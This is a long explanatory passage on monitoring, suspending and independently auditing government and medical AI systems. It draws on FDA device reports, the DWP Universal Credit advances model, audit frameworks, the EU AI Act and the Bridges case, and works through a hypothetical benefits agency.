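The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports about medical devices that use AI through a system designed for physical products rather than statistical ones. Babic and colleagues examined 943 of these reports from between 2010 and 2023, and found that fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of them. Those products may have been worse than others, more widely used, or made by companies that were more conscientious about reporting. The database doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record how often anyone used each device. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't say whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports were classed as deaths, but neither described a death that the device had caused.

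Better reporting forms would fix some of these problems. Babic and colleagues also describe failures that no single report could reveal. A device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease may be working perfectly even if the patient turns out to be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are far too high, but none of those patients could have known this from their own result. Higher error rates for one ethnic group are also impossible to detect from a single case.

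The agency's model is wrong about three of every four people it flags, so officials learn nothing new when one more claimant says her claim was correct. If the proportion of self-employed claimants wrongly flagged rose from 10% to 15%, only the totals would show the change. The agency therefore has to compile those totals regularly as well as read complaints.

Ren and colleagues followed 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This evidence for testing first weakened once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. They estimated that devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with one, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

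For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching problem in either the American reports or the European safety notices. They searched by manufacturer and device name and may have missed some, but about half the recalls apparently came without a public warning in the places where outsiders would look. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem, found for 12 devices, was how people used them. A benefits agency should likewise monitor what its reviewers and debt collectors do with a flag.

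### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but didn't, because a safeguard worked or someone happened to notice it. Regulators of medical AI receive few reports of near misses. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm and only 4% described a near miss.

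An opinion article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, argues that governments should record near misses with AI as factories record accidents. Its example comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales. In July 2026 the High Court recorded that formal submissions made for the CPS in an extradition case had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The CPS said generative AI may have been the immediate source, and blamed inadequate checking. The false citations went unnoticed at one stage of the case, but were discovered before the main hearing and did not affect the outcome. The CPS then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. The article calls this review proportionate but points out that it only establishes whether one person repeated the mistake, and that a colleague following the same steps could still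 make it.

A reviewer at the hypothetical agency might notice that the software is about to hold a payment to someone in hospital, and cancel the hold. The claimant wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know it had happened. The agency would learn from this only if the reviewer recorded it and someone checked how many similar holds less attentive reviewers had let through.

Near-miss counts make bad targets. A rise may mean that staff are noticing more problems and feel able to report them, and if a manager promises to halve the number, staff will probably stop reporting. They will also stay quiet if the agency treats every honest mistake as misconduct, and people at the Dutch tax administration had reason to fear such treatment.

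### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Complaints departments usually settle each case separately, which can leave patterns across cases unnoticed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by contrasting two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. The national vaccine reporting system looks for side effects that occur more often than expected, and it has found many. Academics have found troubling patterns in the bank complaints too, but as far as the researchers know, the complaints have never led to enforcement or new laws. The data could have been more useful if anyone had been responsible for analysing all the complaints together.

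Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding such patterns as reports arrive. It raises an alarm if a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where β is a chosen factor. Officials will want to check the results after every report, but an ordinary test repeated that often would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. This test is sequential, which means it accounts for the repeated checks.

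One version works like a series of bets. For each group, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were β times its share of the population. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £200 is at most 1 in 200. With 20 groups, raising an alarm when any gambler reaches £200 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, the level the researchers used.

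For example, self-employed people are 4% of the invented agency's claimants, so with β set at 2 the gambler bets against a share of 8%. One fair bet multiplies the money by 1.92 when a report comes from a self-employed claimant and by 0.92 when it doesn't. If 13 of the first 50 reports come from self-employed claimants:

1.92¹³ × 0.92³⁷ ≈ 220

The £1 has become £220 and the test flags the group. (The full method also adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.)

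The alarm is based on reports, so inferring harm from it requires an assumption about how often people report harm. If self-employed people file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average claimant, their risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 2 and b = 1.25, that is 1.6 times the average. With b = 2, the reports are compatible with no extra risk. The test can also miss groups that under-report harm, which may include frightened claimants. A group that suffers harm three times as often as others but is a third as likely to report it would have an average rate of reports.

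Dai and colleagues first replayed real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. The test might have found this pattern sooner than investigators did, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and identifying the side effect is often the hardest part.

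The researchers then used real mortgage decisions made by three large American lenders in 2019. They defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy level of debt. Nobody had collected reports of this harm, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who would come forward. With 115 groups and β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to raise its first alarm. The groups it flagged suffered the harm at about 1.7 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

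With 300 complaints a year about held claims, the hypothetical agency would wait between 16 months and just over two years for an alarm at the lower β setting, and at least 15 years at the higher one. These estimates are based on mortgage data, and a larger disparity would trigger an alarm sooner. Even so, a small agency should probably pool its reports with other agencies, start with a low β, and rely mainly on other evidence.

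Somebody also has to run the reporting system. In the 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues note that the organisation operating a model knows most about it and can change it but can also ignore the reports, while an outsider knows little about the model but can apply pressure through the press or the courts. Claimants may fear the agency, so it would be better for a charity or an ombudsman to collect the reports. The agency would still have to supply the size of each group, because the test doesn't work without it.

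### Four phases for British departments

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes organising this work across the British government in four phases: review before deployment, activation, response during live use, and learning shared between departments. It compares the plan with four existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act, whose monitoring rules are among the most prescriptive. All four frameworks cover review before deployment, three contain little about activation, and none sets up a proper way for one public body to learn from another's failures. The CPS shared its lesson internally, which would not have helped a benefits agency using similar software.

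Activation establishes a baseline when a system goes live. During the first weeks, the department would record the kinds of case arriving and how the model performs on them, set alert levels, and formally hand over to the team that will run the service. Amsterdam might have benefited from this step, which could have shown early how far live applicants differed from the cases in the model's training data.

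The proposal has no results yet, but the paper outlines a trial in three to five departments, with at least 18 months of measurement after adoption. Chakraborty classified the frameworks alone and refined the plan in about six discussions with officials at two departments, who did not endorse it. Chakraborty also founded and runs a company that builds tools for activation and live monitoring, and declares this as a material conflict of interest. The plan does not require any particular product, and departments could use existing or open-source tools. Anyone can check the comparison of frameworks against the published texts, so it deserves more weight than the suggestion that departments adopt the plan.

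A baseline also has a limit that the proposal doesn't address. It shows what is usual, and the invented agency usually has 15,000 false alarms a year. About 1,200 people a year, or 7% of the 17,000 who don't ask for emergency money, would go without food or heating. An alert for departures from the baseline wouldn't go off as long as that number stayed steady.

### Indicators tied to claims

The alternative is to take the alert levels from the assurance case. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires this through safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures the system in live use and has a threshold beyond which one specific claim in the case no longer holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count things that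 have already gone wrong, such as collisions, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The invented agency might begin with three.

| Indicator | Claim | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims waiting for review, counted every Friday | C5: every review ends within 14 days | More than 600 | Place fewer holds the next week |
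| Emergency payments that took over 48 hours | C3: everyone who asks is paid within 48 hours | One | Contact the claimant and find the cause |
| People who went without essentials and got no timely help, among 200 held claimants whom a charity telephones each month | C1: holds leave nobody in that position | One | Mark C1 as defeated and look for others |

The length of the queue gives the agency early warning. Reviewers clear 400 claims a week, so a claim that joins a queue of 600 will wait ten or eleven days. If the queue is growing by 100 a week, the agency has two weeks to act before the queue reaches 800 and C5 becomes false. The other thresholds are as low as one because the assurance claims contain the words "everyone" and "nobody". An agency that finds this too strict should publicly weaken the assurance claim rather than quietly tolerate a few exceptions.

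Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false without any indicator crossing its threshold. For example, every emergency payment could arrive on time while other claimants are too frightened to ask for one. They propose checking the indicators by looking for the harm that the top-level claim rules out, even when everything below that claim appears normal. If the charity finds hungry people through its calls in a month when the queue was short and all the payments were prompt, the agency's argument has a gap, like the one the agency's first telephone survey revealed.

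### When to suspend the model

A vehicle manufacturer can respond to a bad indicator by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of certain areas or, in the extreme, grounding the whole fleet. A benefits agency can similarly reduce the number of holds, exempt some claimants or stop using the model. Officials who leave that last decision until something goes wrong will be making it under pressure from whoever needs the savings, so the agency should write the rule before launch. In this example, it stops placing new holds the same day if any of these happens:

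- The monthly calls find three or more people who went without essentials and got no timely help.
- The queue passes 800 claims.
- An outside reviewer concludes that a hold probably contributed to a death or an eviction.
- The charity reaches fewer than 150 of its 200 people for two months running.

The last condition stops the agency from treating missing evidence as good news. The first allows for some bad luck. If one held claimant in 500 were going without help, there would be a less than 1% chance of finding three or more of them in a month's calls. If the rate were one in 100, the chance would be about 32% in any month, and about 90% that it would happen in at least one month out of six. The first survey implied a rate of about 6% among all held claimants (1,200 of 20,000). At that rate, the calls would almost certainly trigger the rule in the first month.

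Officials will probably object most to the third condition. If one false alarm in 1,000 leads to an eviction, there will be about 15 such evictions a year, and if the reviewer hears of them all, the model will rarely run for long. But the agency could prevent most of those evictions by paying rent to landlords during a hold, and the condition gives it a strong reason to do so.

Stopping the model by mistake does relatively little harm. In an average week the model finds 96 errors and causes 288 false alarms. During a suspension the agency would miss those errors at first, but it could check some of the claims after payment and recover part of the money. If the agency instead waited another month for better evidence and a claimant lost their home as a result, it couldn't restore that home.

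Suspending the model protects only the people whose claims it would have flagged next. The agency would also have to release the payments it is still holding, contact everyone the fault may have affected, and correct any record it has sent to another office. Before restarting the model, it should repair the assurance case and show what has changed.

Managers could evade monitoring by raising a threshold whenever the agency nears it, or by telling reviewers to close difficult files early to shorten the queue. The agency should therefore publish the thresholds, count reopened reviews as still waiting, and bar anyone responsible for the savings target from changing the monitoring rules or deciding when the model restarts.

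## Independent audit of government systems

Officials at the hypothetical agency could ignore its rule for suspending the model or misreport the figures the rule depends on. Regulated industries reduce this danger by having someone other than the builder examine the product and its development records.

### What auditors examine in other industries

In aerospace, auditors rely on traceability, the links between each requirement, its source and the part of the design that meets it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) points out that this is hard for machine learning, because nobody can easily say which requirement a learned number inside a model serves. The agency could still trace the decisions around its model. If it holds 385 claims a week, an auditor should be able to find the calculation of reviewers' capacity behind that number and see who approved it.

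Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, which records every requirement, review, test and change, and includes a hazard analysis that they update as they discover new risks. The controls on a device depend on its intended use. A tongue depressor is much the same object as an ice-lolly stick, but its maker intends it for examining patients. If the Dutch "1x1" mark had had a written intended use, such as "check this person's further requests individually", an auditor would have had a reason to ask debt collectors why they treated the mark as proof of fraud.

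Banks have their statistical models validated by staff who did not build them. In 2011 guidance, American regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, no stake in the model's success and enough standing to force changes. Validators examine the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority made independent validation one of its five principles for managing model risk. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Validators who are independent of a model's developers may still work for the same bank.

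Financial auditors took decades to adapt to computers. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual methods and worked "around the computer". According to Raji and colleagues, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s led companies to build more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. An auditor works around the computer in the same way if they check a government agency's policies and training records but never run its model.

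### An audit process from 2020

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, combined these practices into a process for auditing AI before launch, inside the company that builds it. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrated it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a tool to screen for child abuse and the other a smile detector for photo booths.

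During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and who could suffer from it, with help from independent experts and marginalised groups. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. In the mapping stage, they record who made which decisions, interview the engineers and begin a failure analysis. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The smile detector could fail autistic people, or people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less common.

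Next, the auditors collect the project's documents and have the team write any that are missing. In the photo booth example, only 22.1% of the people in the training images were over 46, so the auditors have a reason to test the detector on older faces even before testing begins. In the testing stage, they try the system on ordinary and deliberately difficult inputs and rate the risks they find. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the aims set during scoping, then agree on repairs or recommend that the company abandon the product.

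The main advantage of this process is that internal auditors can see training data and earlier versions of a model, while outsiders can often only submit inputs and study the outputs. But an employer can ignore its own auditors. Raji and colleagues leave open how to choose which systems to audit, so an organisation could avoid awkward findings by never ordering an audit.

### Auditing an assurance case

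An assurance case gives an auditor an argument to challenge as well as documents to review. The best place to start is the weakest inference. Suppose the invented agency now relies on its automatic £200 payment to cover a household's essentials for 14 days. Its case defines essentials as food, heating, medicines and rent, so the payment must cover all four at about £14 a day. Many tenants whose rent falls due during a hold would run out of money. The auditor can see this without opening any files. The agency would have to pay the rent separately or weaken its claim.

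The auditor then reproduces the evidence from the original records rather than the agency's summary. The agency says that last year's longest review took 13 days. Suppose reviewers closed and reopened 240 of the 20,000 reviews, and the software counted each of these as two short reviews. The auditor could find all 240 by searching the database. With only paper files, the auditor would need to draw about 250 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. Even 1,000 files might not be enough if the agency chose them.

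Missing defeaters are harder to find, but two auditors who work separately can estimate how many they have overlooked. Software engineers borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to count wild animals. Suppose one auditor finds 12 serious doubts, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's doubts, so a reasonable guess is that she found half of all there were:

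12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two auditors found 16 doubts, which leaves an estimated total of about four that neither found. That estimate is too low if some doubts are easy for anyone to spot, or if both auditors trained in the same field and have the same blind spots. Pairing a safety engineer with a welfare adviser would make shared blind spots less likely.

The auditor's report should divide the claims into those that passed testing, those that failed and those that nobody could test. Without the last group, readers may assume that every claim the auditor didn't criticise is true.

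### What national auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch national government, examined nine government algorithms in 2022. Its criteria covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the management and security of the computer systems. Each of these areas included ethical questions. Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one basic requirement. The police had not checked for bias in software that predicted where and when incidents were likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judged passport photographs, and could not verify for itself whether the judgements were correct.

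Most of these are failures of control, so they don't prove that the six algorithms harmed anyone. The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the results are weak evidence of how many Dutch algorithms would pass. In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

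Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) audits spending, and its work on benefits has mostly concerned whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers and protects public money. The NAO found that DWP's Targeted Case Review detected errors in 20% of the Universal Credit claims it checked, while a random sample for the department's annual statistics detected them in 24%, so choosing claims at random would apparently have found errors more often. DWP replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the review looks for larger ones. This explanation is plausible, and DWP could test it by applying the same minimum to both.

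The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, examined six examples from across the department. It found that DWP pilots and refines new methods before expanding them, but could do more to share what it learns. The finding is useful for understanding DWP's management, but it is weak evidence of how any one model affects claimants.

### The Universal Credit advances model

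DWP measured the fairness of its advances model in February 2024, and the legal charity Public Law Project obtained the results through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model referred and in the outcomes. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP defended its use of the technology but promised to publish its analysis.

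The result was DWP's *UC Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests made in 2024–25. DWP tested age but none of the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have disclosed it, and too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions. DWP also tested nationality, reported illness and whether people claimed as a couple, none of which it counts as protected.

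The table gives some of DWP's figures as ratios to a comparison group. In the "correct referrals" column, a referral is correct if an employee rejected the request. The last numerical column is the product of the two before it and shows how many correct referrals the model made per request from each group.

| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Share of referrals that were correct | Correct referrals per request | DWP's view |
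|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Consistent |

DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios it calculates differ from parity in the same direction. Couples pass because the model refers them less often than single people and its referrals of them are less often correct. But a couple's referral is only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a single person's. Relative to their comparison groups, couples and people reporting an illness receive the same number of correct referrals per request, yet the model refers couples at more than twice the relative rate.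 An auditor should treat DWP's good verdict on couples as weakly supported.

Testing only whether referrals were equally reliable would reverse three verdicts in the table, passing nationality but failing couples and people who reported an illness. Nationality would fail badly under the measure Amsterdam chose for Smart Check, which counts wrongful flags across a whole group. Referrals are about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, so non-UK nationals are wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as often. DWP accepted that the results for nationality and some age groups needed attention and said it would retrain the model. It also found "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, partly because an employee makes every decision.

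DWP withholds the number of requests the model refers, but its figures set a limit. People aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. No group's rate can exceed 100%, so:

referral rate at 35–44 ≤ 100% / 49.24 ≈ 2.0%

referral rate at 55–65 ≤ 2.80 × 2.03% ≈ 5.7%

The other groups under 66 have lower rates than the 55–65 group, and people aged 66 and over make up only 0.1% of the data, so the model refers fewer than 6% of requests. Referring 6% at random would catch about 6% of fraudulent requests, and DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. The model can therefore catch at most about 17% of the fraud that employees would recognise.

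The figure of 2.9 is too high for the comparison sample DWP describes, which has equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests. The fraud rate in such a sample is at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model could appear at most twice as effective. DWP presumably adjusted the sample to resemble requests as a whole, but an auditor should ask for the calculation.

The model's direct savings are modest. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests, or at most about £700 per request. DWP credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud, and Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that the model accounted for only a small fraction of the reduction. An audit of whether the model is worth its burden on claimants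 should count only the model's own share.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, has since also seen confidential material about the model. It said in August 2026 that DWP had shown it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). This is useful evidence about the inputs, but it does not explain why the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, since other facts about a request may be associated with nationality. The IMA could not publish the details, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

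According to IBTimes UK, researchers have also warned that DWP's newer test, in which a model selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, could disadvantage some claimants. A review can cause distress even if the employee makes the correct decision, so an auditor should examine whom the model selects before DWP expands the test.

### What suppliers disclose

Many public bodies buy their models and depend on the supplier to describe them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored how much the answers disclosed on a scale from 1 to 3.

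Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On testing, 21 FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number.

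An accuracy figure can be useless without a description of the test. One supplier reported 90% accuracy from internal testing. At the invented agency, where about 2.5% of claims contain errors, a program that declared every claim correct would be about 97.5% accurate but would find no errors.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers saw a public FactSheet partly as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". They also worried about legal risk and competitors. Some officials didn't want technical detail, and the coalition mainly checked the forms for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One official described a supplier that answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it.

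The study measured disclosure rather than product quality, so a product with a poor FactSheet might still work well. The sample includes only suppliers who volunteered for the scheme, and others may disclose even less. An auditor should therefore treat a supplier's form as a list of claims to test, and mark unanswered questions as missing evidence.

### Access, appointment and pay

An agency may be unable to give an auditor information it never received. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study that sent records requests to 42 American agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information about their systems, such as the training data. Agencies can fix this most easily before signing a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract could let an independent auditor run the model on test cases it chooses, inspect the training data in confidence and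 learn of every update.

A buyer with few alternative suppliers has less power to insist on an audit clause. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticises the British public sector's dependence on a few large technology providers. Smaller agencies could negotiate together, as the GovAI Coalition's members have begun to do, and refuse to buy from any supplier that rejects such a clause.

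The agency itself can also keep information secret. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP went to court to keep some details of the advances model secret. Officials are reasonably concerned that fraudsters could use a list of risk factors to avoid detection. That would justify withholding the list, but not the number of people referred, the proportion wrongly referred or how either was calculated. An auditor could see everything and publish those results.

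An auditor with access still isn't independent if the agency can choose a more agreeable one next time. DWP told the UK Parliament that it has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by 2030–31, so any auditor it hired would be judging tools that its client needs to meet that target. Company auditing had a similar weakness. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of auditor from an American company's managers to a committee of its board, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

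The NAO is in a stronger position because its head is an officer of the House of Commons and it reports to Parliament. It could not examine every model in depth, but it could choose and supervise specialist auditors, and agencies would pay for the audits through a common fund. The auditors would serve fixed terms and publish their reports without the agency's permission. Agencies would still need a chance to correct factual mistakes, and the auditor could publish an agency's objections alongside the findings.

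### Auditing a system built for the wrong purpose

Critics of audits argue that a favourable report can make something that should not exist look respectable. Raji and colleagues recognise this danger when they compare AI to a power plant that runs reliably but pollutes its surroundings. Reliability tests would never reveal the pollution. Their scoping stage is meant to catch such problems, and their auditors may recommend abandoning a product, but public auditors often have less freedom. For example, the law governing the NAO's value-for-money work bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives.

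The choice of subject can narrow an audit further. The NAO's 2025 investigation covered benefit overpayments but not underpayments. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that claimants had received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, compared with £9.5 billion in overpayments. An auditor could find that DWP runs its fraud models well without considering the people it has underpaid.

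However, refusing to audit a disputed system would leave it running with less scrutiny and deprive its opponents of evidence. The Public Law Project's case against the advances model drew on DWP's own measurements. A better answer to the objection is to state the audit's limits prominently. An auditor could open the report by naming who approved the system's purpose, which alternatives they considered and who objected. If no elected body approved the purpose, the auditor can report that without deciding whether one should have.

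## What the law already requires

Most of the main rules on government algorithms require a benefits agency to produce parts of an assurance case, though none requires a complete one. An auditor can ask for those parts, and the agency can reuse them. The European Union's AI Act has the longest list of duties.

### Risk management under the AI Act

The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes. The second group includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A supplier might argue that a model which only selects claims for review doesn't evaluate eligibility, but the invented agency would find that hard to argue because its model stops payments. The Act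 also exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as a fraud score does.

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A public body that builds and uses its own system is both. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from all hazards combined, must be acceptable. This process resembles the hazard analysis in an assurance case, although the Act does not define "acceptable".

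Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the Act presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the requirement it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for these standards and only one standard published so far, on quality management. The risk management standard is still a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes it as covering risks to fundamental rights as well as safety, with explicit attention to vulnerable people.

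For most stand-alone systems, including those for benefits, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the risk analysis before launch.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 gives public bodies a separate duty as deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows also extends to private companies that provide public services. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe six things:

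- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- the kinds of people it could affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not set a level of harm at which the deployer must abandon the system.

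The European Commission's draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). Deployers will have to use the final version and update it when their answers change. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems.

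That trial will be useful because many organisations lack the skills to fill in such a form well. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess its risks to people's rights.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about a system for as long as it is in use. The provider must have a written monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator.

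Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can be reportable even if nobody was physically hurt. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. When the incident concerns fundamental rights, the regulator passes the report to the public bodies that protect those rights.

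The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The reports will work less well for harms that are visible only when groups are compared. DUO, the Dutch student grant agency, accused a disproportionate number of students with a migration background, but each accusation looked like an ordinary case. The 15-day reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of an incident, and an agency that never compares groups may never become aware of one.

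The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, now lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency that holds no such data would still have to collect it first.

### When the duties begin

The same amendment postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems, largely because the standards and the national regulators were late. The official text published by the European Union confirms two dates for public bodies:

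- The requirements apply to new stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.
- Systems already in use by then come under the Act when their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes.

Suppose the invented agency were in the EU and launched its model in November 2027. The model would be exempt from the rules for 32 months after they began to apply to new systems. At 15,000 false alarms a year, it would wrongly flag 40,000 people in that time. The agency would also have a reason to avoid redesigning the model, even to fix a fault, because a significant change would end the exemption.

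Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027.

### Bridges and the British equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 already requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained what this duty means for software.

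South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist of faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged this in court. The court held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier.

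The police also pointed out that nobody was stopped unless people, including an officer, had checked the match. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, partly because people make mistakes too. DWP similarly justifies continuing to use its Universal Credit advances model by saying that an employee makes every decision. After *Bridges*, that safeguard cannot replace testing. DWP does test the model, but for only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, and *Bridges* doesn't settle whether that is enough.

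The court ruled that the force had acted unlawfully by failing to check whether the software was biased, though it did not find that the software was biased. Assurance cases have a similar rule, under which a claim fails if nobody can support it. However, "due regard" is a duty about process, so a public body can investigate, find a disparity, consider it properly and lawfully decide to continue.

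### British transparency records and the risk toolkit

Government policy, not statute, requires central government departments to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which DWP published its record of the advances model. A record covers what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, and its main risks and safeguards. Outsiders can learn from it that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge it. The department writes its own record, and no independent reviewer has to confirm it.

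The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on the British government's website in September, is guidance intended as a "starting point". It lists questions about fairness, redress, security and other subjects. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. If an impact can't be quantified, they consult stakeholders and experts and agree on a "sensible" score.

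The method has the weaknesses of other risk matrices, and its likelihood scale adds one more. A score of 1 means a probability below 5%, and a score of 5 means one above 80%, but the scale does not specify whether this is the probability per person or per year. Suppose one false alarm in 1,000 leads to an eviction, and the agency gives eviction the highest impact score:

| How the team words the risk | Probability | Likelihood × impact |
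|---|---|---|
| A particular false alarm leads to an eviction | 0.1% | 1 × 5 = 5 |
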